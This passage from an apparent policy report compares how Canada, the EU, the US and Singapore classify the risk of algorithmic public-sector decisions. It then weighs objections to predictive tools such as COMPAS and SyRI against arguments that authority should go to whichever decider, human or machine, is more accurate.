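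The weights are also surprising for a scheme built around harm. The impact area, which covers effects on rights, health and income and how long they last, is worth 52 points, or 31 per cent of the total, while data is worth 55. A system with the maximum score for impact and decision type and zero in the other four areas would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which would put it at Level II and allow it to decide alone. Few real systems would score zero in those four areas, but a department handling sensitive records from many sources may reach Level III more easily than one whose simple program can do grave damage.

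A real assessment has the same pattern. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorted a backlog of old unemployment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. It predicted whether recalculating a claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department could close the claims with no predicted change. The system scored 27 points on an early version of the questionnaire and was rated Level II. Fourteen of those points came from questions about data, and only six from questions about reversibility, duration and the effects on people and the environment.

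The department said that the model was 90 per cent accurate on the "no change" group, and that only about 10 per cent of recalculations led to any change. If the accuracy figure means that nine in ten claims in that group were correctly labelled, closing claims at random would have done about as well. The department estimated that a claimant wrongly placed in that group would lose $300 (the median) or $900 (the average). An average three times the median means that a few people stood to lose far more than the rest, which a single rating of "little to no impact" on economic interests does not show.

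The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for another unemployment insurance tool give a score of 30 and a rating of Level I. The tool scored more points than the backlog model but got a lower level, because the level depends on the share of the maximum score. The tool was assessed with a later questionnaire that had more points available. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable, and no score measures harm directly.

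Some systems are exempt from the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes programs that only do calculations or apply clear criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. This exclusion draws on the view that fixed rules are safe to automate. It applies no matter how much depends on the rule, so a miscoded age limit could cut people off from a benefit in a system that never had an impact assessment. The directive also does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, or to systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them.

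Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has adopted a limit that does not depend on a score. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, its automated systems may approve applications but cannot refuse them or recommend refusal to an officer. Both sides in Australia could probably accept this division. In immigration, a wrong refusal can separate a family. The department also trains officers not to read anything into a case that a tool has not approved automatically, though an officer who knows how the tool works may still find the missing approval hard to ignore.

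### The European list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, a regulation of 2024, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It does not ask agencies to calculate either one for each system. Lawmakers did the sorting in advance by listing "high-risk" uses in Annex III. Several of them are largely or entirely the work of the state:

- deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them;
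- sorting emergency calls and setting priorities for police, fire and ambulance services;
- police work such as judging the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend;
- assessing migrants' risks and helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications;
- helping judges to research and interpret facts and law.

The annex also covers education, hiring and the safety of roads and water, gas and electricity supplies, where public bodies are often the users.

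Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (normally its developer) must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. A public body that uses such a system must usually assess the effects on fundamental rights first. But unlike Canada's Level III, the high-risk label does not require a person to make the final decision. The Act removes the machine's authority entirely only for the practices it bans, which include predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime.

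Article 6 of the 2024 Act exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, or prepares material for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their behaviour, reliability or economic situation. Software that converts scanned benefit claims into text could be exempt, but software that estimates each claimant's honesty could not. This makes the Act the scheme that comes closest to combining human impact with the first criterion, modelling people.

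These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, and says the new dates will not move if the standards are late again. The bans have applied since February 2025, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national regulators gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

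Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start are covered only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline, which the 2024 Act set at 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that installs a risk model in 2027 could therefore run it for years before the high-risk rules apply to it. On the view that people whom an error would hurt most should get the most protection, it is odd that public authorities were given so long, since the people subject to them often cannot go elsewhere.

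### High-impact AI in the United States

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It replaced a 2024 memorandum that had separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety. The new memorandum has one category, "high-impact" AI, which covers any system whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights and privacy; access to housing, credit, jobs and government services; health and safety; and critical infrastructure.

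The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, among them judging claims for federal benefits and assessing the risk that individuals pose in law enforcement. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing. For everything that stays in the category, it must follow these minimum practices:

- test the system before using it;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor performance and harmful effects;
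- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer people affected a way to appeal;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they met these requirements, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. The memorandum requires oversight suited to the use, but it does not require a person to make the final decision. An agency could let a system decide claims without human review if the agency judged that testing, monitoring and appeals were enough.

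An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system by finding, in writing, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or that it would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Only the first ground follows from the concern with harm. For example, delaying a flood warning to consult the public could lead to deaths. The second ground may be easiest to meet where an error would reach the most people, because the systems whose interruption would most disrupt an agency's work are often those that decide the most cases.

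In December 2025 OMB issued another memorandum, M-26-04, on what agencies' contracts for language models must say about the models' accuracy and neutrality. It is separate from the high-impact category. Neither M-25-21 nor the EU's AI Act covers national security systems, where an error may do the most harm.

### Singapore's matrix

Singapore's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, whose second edition appeared in 2020, is voluntary guidance written mainly for companies. Under it, an organisation separately rates the probability and the severity of harm to the person its decision concerns. Each is rated low or high, which gives four combinations.

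| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| High severity | A child protection score that seldom leads to a wrongful removal | A fraud score that often stops honest claimants' payments |
| Low severity | A camera that issues a wrong $50 notice once in a hundred | A chatbot that often sends people to the wrong form |

Multiplying likelihood by severity could give the child protection score and the chatbot the same value. The matrix puts them in opposite corners, so an official can see that the score's harms are rare but severe, while the chatbot's are frequent but minor.

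The organisation then chooses among three arrangements. A person can make the decision with the system's advice, supervise the system and take over when something unexpected happens, or let it run alone. The framework does not assign an arrangement to each box. It suggests also considering whether the harm is physical, whether it can be reversed, and whether involving a person is feasible, which it may not be in high-speed trading. The matrix helps people think about the choice, but two careful organisations could reach different answers from the same box. Canada's score gives a definite answer but produces odd results near its thresholds.

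In January 2026 Singapore introduced a framework for AI agents. It treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as one factor in how bad an error could be, and recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps.

### Reversibility, scale and influence

The four schemes agree that harm matters and part over how to count it.

| | Canada | EU AI Act | US M-25-21 | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
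| Who rates the harm? | The department, by questionnaire | Lawmakers, by a list of uses | The agency, starting from a list of presumed uses | The organisation |
| Does reversibility count? | Yes, as part of the score | When the Commission considers adding a use to the list | Not in the definition | Yes, as a further factor |
| Does the number of people count? | Mainly for how often to review the assessment | When the Commission considers adding a use | Not in the definition, but small pilots can be exempt | No, the matrix looks at one person at a time |
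| Does software that only advises count? | Yes | Yes, with exemptions | If it is a principal basis for the decision | Advice is one of the permitted arrangements |

Reversibility most clearly separates the parking notices from the child removals, yet none of the schemes makes it decisive. In Canada a department could answer that a decision is irreversible and still end up at Level II if its other answers score low. The EU's Act is stricter in one respect, because the Commission, when it weighs a new use, may not treat an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Canada's unemployment insurance department, by contrast, rated its closed recalculations "reversible". The department had a process for challenging decisions, but a claimant can use it only if she knows her file was closed.

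The number of people affected gets even less attention. A municipal benefits office with 300 claimants and a national one with three million face the same European duties if they use the same kind of system. That is reasonable for the individual, since an error harms a person just as much when it affects no one else. But if a city sends drivers 200,000 notices a year and each contains a $50 error, the public loses $10 million a year. Severity would still be low under the Singaporean matrix, because each driver loses only $50.

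How the rules treat advisory software may matter most in practice, since most public systems inform or recommend. Suppose a benefits agency uses a fraud-risk score to choose which claims an investigator opens. A flagged claimant would go through the same investigation in Canada, the European Union or the United States, but the rules treat the score differently. Canada's directive applies, because it covers any score, summary or recommendation that reaches an officer during the decision. Under the European Act, the agency cannot call the score merely preparatory if the software profiles claimants, though lawyers could still argue about whether choosing whom to investigate is part of revoking a benefit. In the United States, the agency could say that the investigator's findings were the principal basis for stopping payment and that the score only prompted the investigation.

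Singapore's framework treats a system that only recommends as one with a person in control, so changing a system from deciding to recommending can make a dangerous use acceptable. Canada's Level III has a similar effect because it requires a person to make the final decision, and the directive still applies to the system's advice. Both rely on officials who will sometimes disagree with the system.

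## The view that the state should not act on predictions about individuals

Canada's directive allows a Level III system to predict how someone will behave as long as an official makes the final decision. Some critics think this safeguard misses the problem because what a system predicts matters more than how well people supervise it. They think a prediction that a defendant is likely to commit another crime is a bad reason to jail him, even if a careful judge reviews it.

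Wang, Kapoor and two colleagues at Princeton University and Microsoft Research make the fullest case for this view in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023).

### What counts as predictive optimisation

They use "predictive optimisation" for systems that meet three conditions:

- the system uses machine learning;
- it predicts a future outcome;
- someone uses the prediction to make a decision about an individual.

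A college that admits everyone above a certain test score does not meet the three conditions, because it uses no machine learning. A college whose model copies its admissions officers' past decisions does not meet them either, because the model predicts nothing about the future. A college that uses a machine learning model to predict each applicant's first-year grades, and admits those with the highest predicted grades, meets all three.

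Prediction in this sense is narrower than modelling people. The automatic disability budget estimates what help someone needs now, so it falls outside the definition. A fraud-risk score is a borderline case. Whether a claim is false is a fact about the present, but the agency cannot observe it directly, so the model estimates it from other claimants' records, much as it would estimate a future event. Most of the objections to prediction also apply to fraud-risk scores.

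The four researchers searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely. Two of the eight are mainly government tools. COMPAS scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending or missing court, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The other six include software for hiring, lending and life insurance.

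They raise seven objections and report at least partial evidence that each applies to all eight systems. This result is weaker than it sounds because they chose the eight for the importance of the decisions and the wide use of the tools, and because "partial" evidence could come from a similar system or from their own reasoning.

### Knowing what will happen and knowing what to do

Suppose a model correctly predicts that two students will drop out of college. One is failing her courses and the other is moving to another city. Tutoring might keep the first enrolled but would do nothing for the second. A model can predict who will leave without being able to predict who would stay if the college helped.

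The same gap appears in court. A judge who sees a defendant's risk score for missing a hearing can release him, set bail or jail him. But Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed hearings, and a judge could not learn that from a risk score. The decision can also change the outcome, since higher bail may make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

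The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors defend the use of prediction by comparing some policy decisions to carrying an umbrella. The umbrella does not affect the weather, so a good forecast is all you need. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who will die within months. They calculated that giving the operations planned for the riskiest tenth of patients to healthier patients instead would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but would delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

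Wang and colleagues object that this makes nearly four people wait for each futile operation avoided, and that the model assumes everyone at the same risk of death would benefit equally. They found no real example of an umbrella problem. Choosing which tax returns to check seems to come close, however. An audit does not change what a taxpayer has already written on the form, so if the office only wants to recover unpaid tax, a prediction of who owes most gives it most of the information it needs.

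All four later joined a much larger group of researchers, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who also point out that accurate predictive systems sometimes fail to improve people's lives.

### Measuring one thing and caring about another

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but nobody has a record of all crimes, so the developers of the COMPAS risk score used arrests instead. This counts someone who reoffends without getting caught as a success and someone arrested without good reason as a failure. Because the police arrest Black Americans disproportionately, the score will tend to overstate their risk.

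A health programme had a similar problem. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its software, Optum's ImpactPro, predicted their medical costs instead. People who have trouble getting care have lower medical costs, so the software made them look healthier than they were.

Allegheny County cannot observe maltreatment directly, so its model predicts whether a child will enter foster care, or whether someone will report the family again, within two years. Officials decide foster care placements, so the model may become very good at predicting what they will do without becoming any better at finding children in danger.

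Social scientists often use imperfect measures, but usually to study averages. When the state uses such a measure to make predictions about individuals, the mismatch between the measure and what it is supposed to measure can lead the state to investigate a particular family.

### Five more objections

A system's training data may not represent the place where an agency uses it. The Public Safety Assessment, another American tool for pre-trial decisions, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The same score therefore indicates a much lower risk in those places, and judges who rely on it will jail too many people.

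People's lives are also hard to forecast by any method. COMPAS had 137 pieces of information about each defendant and predicted about as accurately as a formula that used two.

Errors may fall unequally on different groups even when a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose that, in each of two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those with a "high" score reoffend and 10 per cent of those with a "low" score do. If 40 people reoffend in group A and 20 in group B, then 24 of the 60 people in group A who do not reoffend had a high score, compared with 8 of the 80 in group B.

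| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, people who do not reoffend | 24 | 8 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 60 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a high score as a harmless person in the other group. The developers could equalise these rates only by letting a high score mean something different in each group. A better algorithm would not remove this conflict, but a human forecaster with equally consistent estimates would face it too.

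People need a way to challenge mistakes, and providing one uses up the staff time that automation was supposed to save. A fault in the Allegheny system gave some families the wrong score, and they could not complain because they did not know about it.

Finally, people may change their behaviour to get a better score. American transplant planners once considered giving kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life. This would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their health, because patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant. That was one reason the proposal failed.

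An agency can fix some of these problems by using local data, a simpler formula or a proper appeals process. Wang and colleagues accept this, but think each fix makes the system less like the cheap, ready-made product that made prediction attractive. They want the developer and the agency to show that a system is justified before using it, and offer 27 questions for them to answer. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the 2024 published version drops that phrase but still puts the burden of proof on the developer and the agency.

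They object to some uses of prediction more than others. They would let a travel agency predict who wants a holiday, because little depends on it. They ask for stronger justification when the consequences are severe, when the decision imposes a burden, when the person has no alternative, and when the decision-maker is a government. Their argument touches on all three criteria, though they do not combine them into a scale.

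### A practitioner's rule

Kaplan-Moss, who praised the idea of predicting wildfires, proposes a simpler rule, that public bodies should never use AI to predict social outcomes such as job performance or reoffending. He would let them use it for perception (reading scanned documents, for example), for judgements such as sorting spam, and for generating text, but only to assist a person who then acts.

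A bail score fails this test even if a judge makes the final decision. Software that helps a public defender search through evidence passes. A speed camera that uses AI to read number plates fails if it sends out fines without an official's involvement. Wang and colleagues' objections do not apply to the camera, because it predicts nothing.

Kaplan-Moss bases his ban partly on the claim that nearly all such predictions are no better than guesswork. That is too strong, since even the rejected kidney score ranked pairs of patients correctly 68 per cent of the time, and guessing would get 50 per cent right. Kaplan-Moss also argues that biased training data would bias even accurate predictions. Willison (2024), in *Ethical Applications of AI to Public Sector Problems*, gives a better reason for keeping people in charge. He is comfortable riding in a driverless car, but he wants a person to take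 responsibility for morally ambiguous decisions, because a person can show empathy and answer for the choice.

### The moral objection to judging by forecast

Critics of the risk-scoring tool COMPAS have mostly objected to its errors, especially its higher rate of false positives for Black defendants. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error*, asks whether the tool would be just if that difference disappeared. Jailing someone because of a risk score is meant to prevent a crime they may never commit, not to punish one they have committed, so it arguably fails to treat them as a responsible person who could choose otherwise. Narayanan thinks the question deserves debate but does not take a side.

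A forecast is also hard to contest. If an agency accuses a woman of hiding her earnings, she can produce her bank statements. If it says instead that 30 per cent of people with records like hers hide earnings, every fact in her file may be correct. Proving her honesty would not disprove the figure, because it implies that 70 per cent of these people do not hide earnings. A defendant jailed on a forecast is worse off, because he cannot show that he would have behaved well if released.

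But the law often treats people according to what others like them have done. A careful 15-year-old cannot get a driving licence because other 15-year-olds crash. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its age limit with a model predicting each teenager's accident risk. Accidents fall at first, and more teenagers get licences. Yet families cannot plan, teenagers who are refused do not know why, and people move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their scores.

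An age limit generalises more crudely than the model does, so generalising cannot be the whole objection. Unlike the model's predictions, an age limit is something everyone can see and argue about, and people know when they will pass it. The moral objection is therefore strongest when a forecast burdens people for reasons they can neither know nor change. It is much weaker when a college uses a forecast to offer a struggling student free tutoring.

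### Two European bans

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act bans social scoring and some predictions of crime. Social scoring means rating people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including characteristics that a system has only inferred or predicted. The Act bans this scoring if it leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

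*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a town that may not rate residents' trustworthiness on things like late library books and then withdraw benefits from those with low scores. A tax office may not use taxpayers' social habits to choose which returns to inspect, but a welfare agency may estimate fraud risk from lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. The ban limits which data may be used and what consequences may follow, but allows most forecasting. Involving an official does not make a banned score lawful if the score still plays a sufficiently important part in the decision.

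The ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits comes closer to the moral objection. Its rationale is that people should answer for what they have actually done. Under the ban, police could not predict who will become a terrorist from age, nationality, address and type of car alone. The Commission thinks the ban would probably also cover a tool that rates a child as dangerous because of a sibling's score.

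The ban still allows police to use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. For a profile combined with other facts to fall outside the ban, those facts must be substantial. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that predictions about places and about administrative offences also fall outside it. The ban therefore does not cover a benefits agency that predicts breaches punishable only by an administrative fine, though the ban on social scoring may still apply.

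Tools outside the ban can still have serious faults. An investigation found that OxRec, a reoffending score that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year, had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The justice ministry told the service to change the tool or stop using it. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists outdated data, breaches of privacy law and a risk of discrimination among the tool's faults, all of which a better tool might avoid.

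### Why the Dutch court rejected SyRI

Critics of prediction often cite the Dutch case on System Risk Indication (SyRI), a fraud-detection network. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI had no binding effect (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

SyRI could draw on 17 categories of data. If a person's files matched the risk model, the minister could issue a "risk report", which stayed on a register for up to two years. Nobody had to tell the person about it. According to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020), a report could lead to desk research, a home visit or a hearing to prepare sanctions.

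The government denied that SyRI predicted offences. It said the system used a simple decision tree to compare existing records and look for discrepancies. The Hague District Court could not check this because the government kept the risk model secret. The government feared that people would adjust their conduct if they knew the indicators, a worry about gaming that Wang and colleagues also raise. But secrecy prevents anyone from challenging the result.

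The SyRI law failed because its safeguards were too weak to strike a fair balance with the right to private life, and because people could not see or verify how the system worked. The judges also warned that, without more information, SyRI's focus on poor neighbourhoods might amount to discrimination. But they did not rule that a state may never profile its citizens. They accepted that fraud was a pressing social problem, which OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from the Netherlands on digital welfare states and human rights* describes as disappointing, and they left open whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of data protection law. On this reasoning, a new law with an open risk model and proper notice to the people concerned might have survived.

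### Officials predict too

A judge setting bail has to predict whether the defendant will return to court, and a caseworker has to predict whether a child will be safe at home. If the state bans risk scores, officials still make these predictions, but nobody can inspect or test them. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased.

Opponents of individual prediction argue that officials at least discuss what is fair while making decisions, whereas a model applies one definition of fairness to everybody. They add that an agency can often avoid individual forecasts. It can hold a lottery among applicants who meet a minimum standard, or try to make the benefit less scarce. It can also use broad public categories, as the United States did with the first COVID-19 vaccines. The order of age groups reflected the risk of death, but health workers went near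 the front partly as a reward for the dangers they had faced. People could see where they stood in the queue and argue about the order.

These alternatives work best for handing out scarce benefits, and are little use to a child protection hotline worker who has twenty reports and enough investigators for five. A lottery would be reckless, and any category she used would be a rough prediction. Wang and colleagues concede that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. In a case like this, the agency has to ask whether she chooses better with a predictive score or without one.

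## The view that authority should go to whichever decides better

A child protection agency can ask whether its hotline workers choose better with or without a score, and it could ask the same about any decision it makes. Several scholars of administrative law think the answer should determine who decides. In their view, people have no inherent right to discretion, and high stakes strengthen the case for the more accurate decider.

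The argument starts from the person affected. A woman wrongly refused a benefit cannot pay her rent, whether a tired clerk or a faulty program refused her. If the program would make half as many wrong refusals, keeping the clerk leaves more people without rent money for the sake of a principle.

### What officials get wrong

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) describes at length how human judgment fails. People tire, forget, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and judge others partly by race and sex. Groups often exaggerate their members' shared mistakes instead of correcting them. One example is the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven. The paper does not claim that AI would have stopped the launch, and human failures alone do not show that AI would decide better.

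Officials also disagree with one another about similar cases. Results in the American disability benefits system differ markedly from one official to the next, and criminal sentences vary with the defendant's race. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared asylum judges in the same Miami building and found that Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and 88 per cent before another. Unless the two judges received very different cases, the outcome depended heavily on which judge heard the case, though we can't tell from the gap which judge was closer to the law.

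*Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) adds two items to the list: corruption, such as steering contracts to political allies, and the cost of paying people for semi-routine work. The paper uses "artificial discretion" to mean AI that supports or replaces an official's judgement.

Software may also be easier to correct, provided someone discovers the fault. An agency can change one biased algorithm, whereas retraining thousands of officials is slow and may not work.

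### Comparing a machine with what happens now

Coglianese and Lai do not think agencies should automate whatever they can. They set four preconditions:

- The agency has the money, staff and computing power to build, test and oversee the system.
- Someone can state its goal precisely enough for a machine-learning algorithm to optimise it.
- Enough relevant data exist, which rules out one-off questions such as whether a particular defendant drove through a particular junction on a particular day.
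- The training data fit the people to whom the agency will apply the system.

A system does not have to meet any of these perfectly. A model that forecasts employment well in ordinary years may fail in a pandemic, but an economist may fail too. The model only has to cope with the change better than the economist does.

If a system passes, the agency compares it with the present arrangement on accuracy, speed, cost and consistency, on how it would treat the people who use it or are subject to it, and on its effects on everyone else. The system may do better on some of these and worse on others. Coglianese and Lai would let a postal service accept a few more missorted letters in return for a large saving, but would not accept more errors to save money when the task is finding safety risks on an oil rig. They suggest running the system alongside staff for a while, publishing the results, and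 continuing to check it before the agency loses the people who know how to do the job.

Young and colleagues use a similar baseline, an official doing the same task without AI, and apply five criteria.

| Criterion | How artificial discretion compares |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Often better where a task needs little discretion. Nobody knows at what point officials become better. |
| Efficiency | Better for any single task the system can complete |
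| Equity | A serious concern, especially in predictive policing |
| Manageability | Elected politicians gain control over staff, but cheap expansion tempts agencies into overambitious projects |
| Political feasibility | Unsettled, because people have not agreed which uses are legitimate |

Efficiency is the only advantage that AI systems have over people at every level of discretion. An agency under pressure to save money may therefore adopt a system because it is sure of that advantage, and Young and colleagues warn against giving too much weight to cost.

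Comparing an AI system with the existing service can make the system look better than it should. Coglianese and Lai point out that an imperfect chatbot may be much better than hours of waiting on the telephone. But an agency that dismissed half its telephone staff could use the resulting queue to justify the chatbot. A fairer test would also compare the chatbot with what the agency could achieve by spending the same money on people.

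### Whether people have a right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. If everyone had such a right in general, a machine's greater accuracy would not be enough to justify letting it decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considered four possible justifications for such a right and rejected them all.

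The first is accuracy. Huq thinks that where people and machines can do the same task, the machine will often wrongly flag fewer people and wrongly clear fewer.

Another justification is that people need to take part in the decision and hear the reasons for it. But officials often give no reasons, as when police stop someone in the street, and a defendant without legal training may find a court as baffling as an algorithm. Human decisions do not always protect dignity either. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, a review of the article in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese highlights Huq's point that a claimant may find it more humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her failings than to have a machine do it.

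Huq also examines the claim that the state owes each person individual consideration, which is central to the case for reserving discretion for people. He doubts that officials reliably provide it. The last justification for a right to a human decision is that cheap automated decisions may give the state more power over its citizens. Huq shares this worry but thinks an individual right is a weak remedy, because scattered and vulnerable people seldom change an institution by each asking for a human to decide.

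Huq excludes machines from decisions that involve moral judgement and from cases where nobody can measure what the machine would have to predict. This rules out many trials, but machines could still handle welfare determinations and predictions for bail and sentencing. Where machines can decide, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that respects due process, privacy and equality.

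Huq uses Flint, Michigan, to show the harm that a preference for human decisions can do. In 2018 the city stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes because residents objected. It went back to having people choose where to look, and they found far fewer defective pipes. The example suits Huq's argument because the tool made predictions about pipes rather than people.

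His position is harder to defend when it comes to appeals. In his Psyche article *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines an automated system that correctly gives some students low grades. If mostly wealthy parents appeal, and human markers give way to them, the appeals add errors. He therefore wants reviewers to examine the system's overall performance as well as single cases. But someone wrongly refused a benefit needs the money now, and an improvement to the system may help only later applicants. So a defender of machine decisions has good reason to keep individual appeals, even if some lead to wrong decisions.

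Coglianese expects the legal argument to reverse eventually, with people demanding machine decisions because they are better. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the procedure an agency owes someone depends on what that person stands to lose, the risk of error and the burden on the government. Coglianese and Lai infer that if an algorithm makes fewer errors at a lower cost, due process might one day require the agency to use it.

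### The New York bail study

People who hold this view often cite *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), a study of bail in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on cases that New York City courts heard between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm used only information that judges had at the bail hearing, such as the current charge and criminal record, and left out race, ethnicity and sex. It predicted whether a defendant would return to court, because New York law required judges to consider only that.

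In a simulation, the algorithm's choices would have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 per cent with no rise in crime, or cut crime by about a quarter with the same number in jail. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, though the results also held for new arrests. A national dataset gave similar results.

The researchers also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions. Comparing its predictions with the actual decisions suggested that judges treat noise as information. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US government digest of the study, gives the defendant's demeanour as an example of what may sway a judge.

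These comparisons face what statisticians call the selective labels problem. Researchers can see whether a defendant returned to court only if a judge released him. Suppose two young men have the same alarming record. One has his mother and his employer in court to vouch for him, so the judge releases him, and he comes back. The other has no one to vouch for him, and the judge jails him. The data contain only the first man's outcome, so an algorithm trained without information about who came to court will predict that men with this record are safe to release.

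Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of the problem because some judges release more people than others, and chance largely determines which judge a defendant meets. In an invented example, a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 900. The researchers take those 900 and treat the 100 with the highest risk predicted by the algorithm as if they had been jailed.

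| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Lenient judge plus algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 800 | 900 | 800 |
| Failed to return to court | 64 | 90 | 50 |

The strict judge and the algorithm both leave 800 people free, but 14 fewer fail to return under the algorithm. The outcomes are all known because the lenient judge released all 800 people in the last column.

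The method can only test what happens when the algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge would. Reducing the jail population means releasing people whom judges detained, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done from similar defendants who went free. The 42 per cent figure therefore rests on a stronger assumption than the comparison in the table.

According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the study also considered only whether judges should release or detain defendants, not whether they should set bail or how much. Its result comes from a simulation in which the algorithm replaces the judge, so it does not show how judges behave when they receive the algorithm's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

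Missing outcomes also make bias hard to measure. To know how many harmless Black defendants a score would jail, researchers need to know which jailed defendants were harmless. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) develops a statistical method for estimating this in bail cases.

The same gap appears wherever an official's choice determines what anyone later learns. A benefits agency, for example, finds fraud only in the claims it investigates. To fill this gap, it can investigate a random sample of claims that neither its staff nor its software suspects, but a court can hardly release a random sample of people it considers dangerous.

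Inspections of businesses raise fewer of these difficulties, because a factory chosen wrongly only undergoes an unnecessary visit. Coglianese and Lai cite research by Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), which estimated that machine learning could help regulators find up to 600 per cent more breaches of water pollution rules by better choosing which plants to inspect.

### Delegating to AI as legislatures delegate to agencies

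An AI system may decide better than the people who oversee it and still pursue the wrong aim, and they may be unable to tell. Legislatures have long had this problem with expert agencies, and Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes borrowing the legislatures' solutions. The paper covers only the use of AI systems to help govern AI, but the same solutions could apply to other public decisions.

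Under American law, Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has to be explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests that people should likewise delegate to AI for specific, limited purposes and keep some matters, such as military use of autonomous AI, under close human direction. Courts that cannot judge whether an agency's science is right can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo would ask the same of an AI system, and would let the people affected comment before it decides.

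One of Caputo's examples is setting the threshold at which a new AI system needs a full safety evaluation. An AI could do the research and propose a threshold, and an accountable person would accept or reject it.

The comparison is weakest on the clarity of the instructions. As Coglianese and Lai note, the US Supreme Court has accepted "public interest, convenience, and necessity" as an intelligible principle. Human commissioners can apply that phrase, but a machine-learning algorithm cannot optimise it until someone turns it into a measurable goal. Coglianese and Lai think this could make an algorithm more accountable than an agency, since its aim is written down. They are right about the aim, but much of the judgement passes to whoever writes it down, as with the Dutch student grant software.

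### AI as a way to see what agencies are doing

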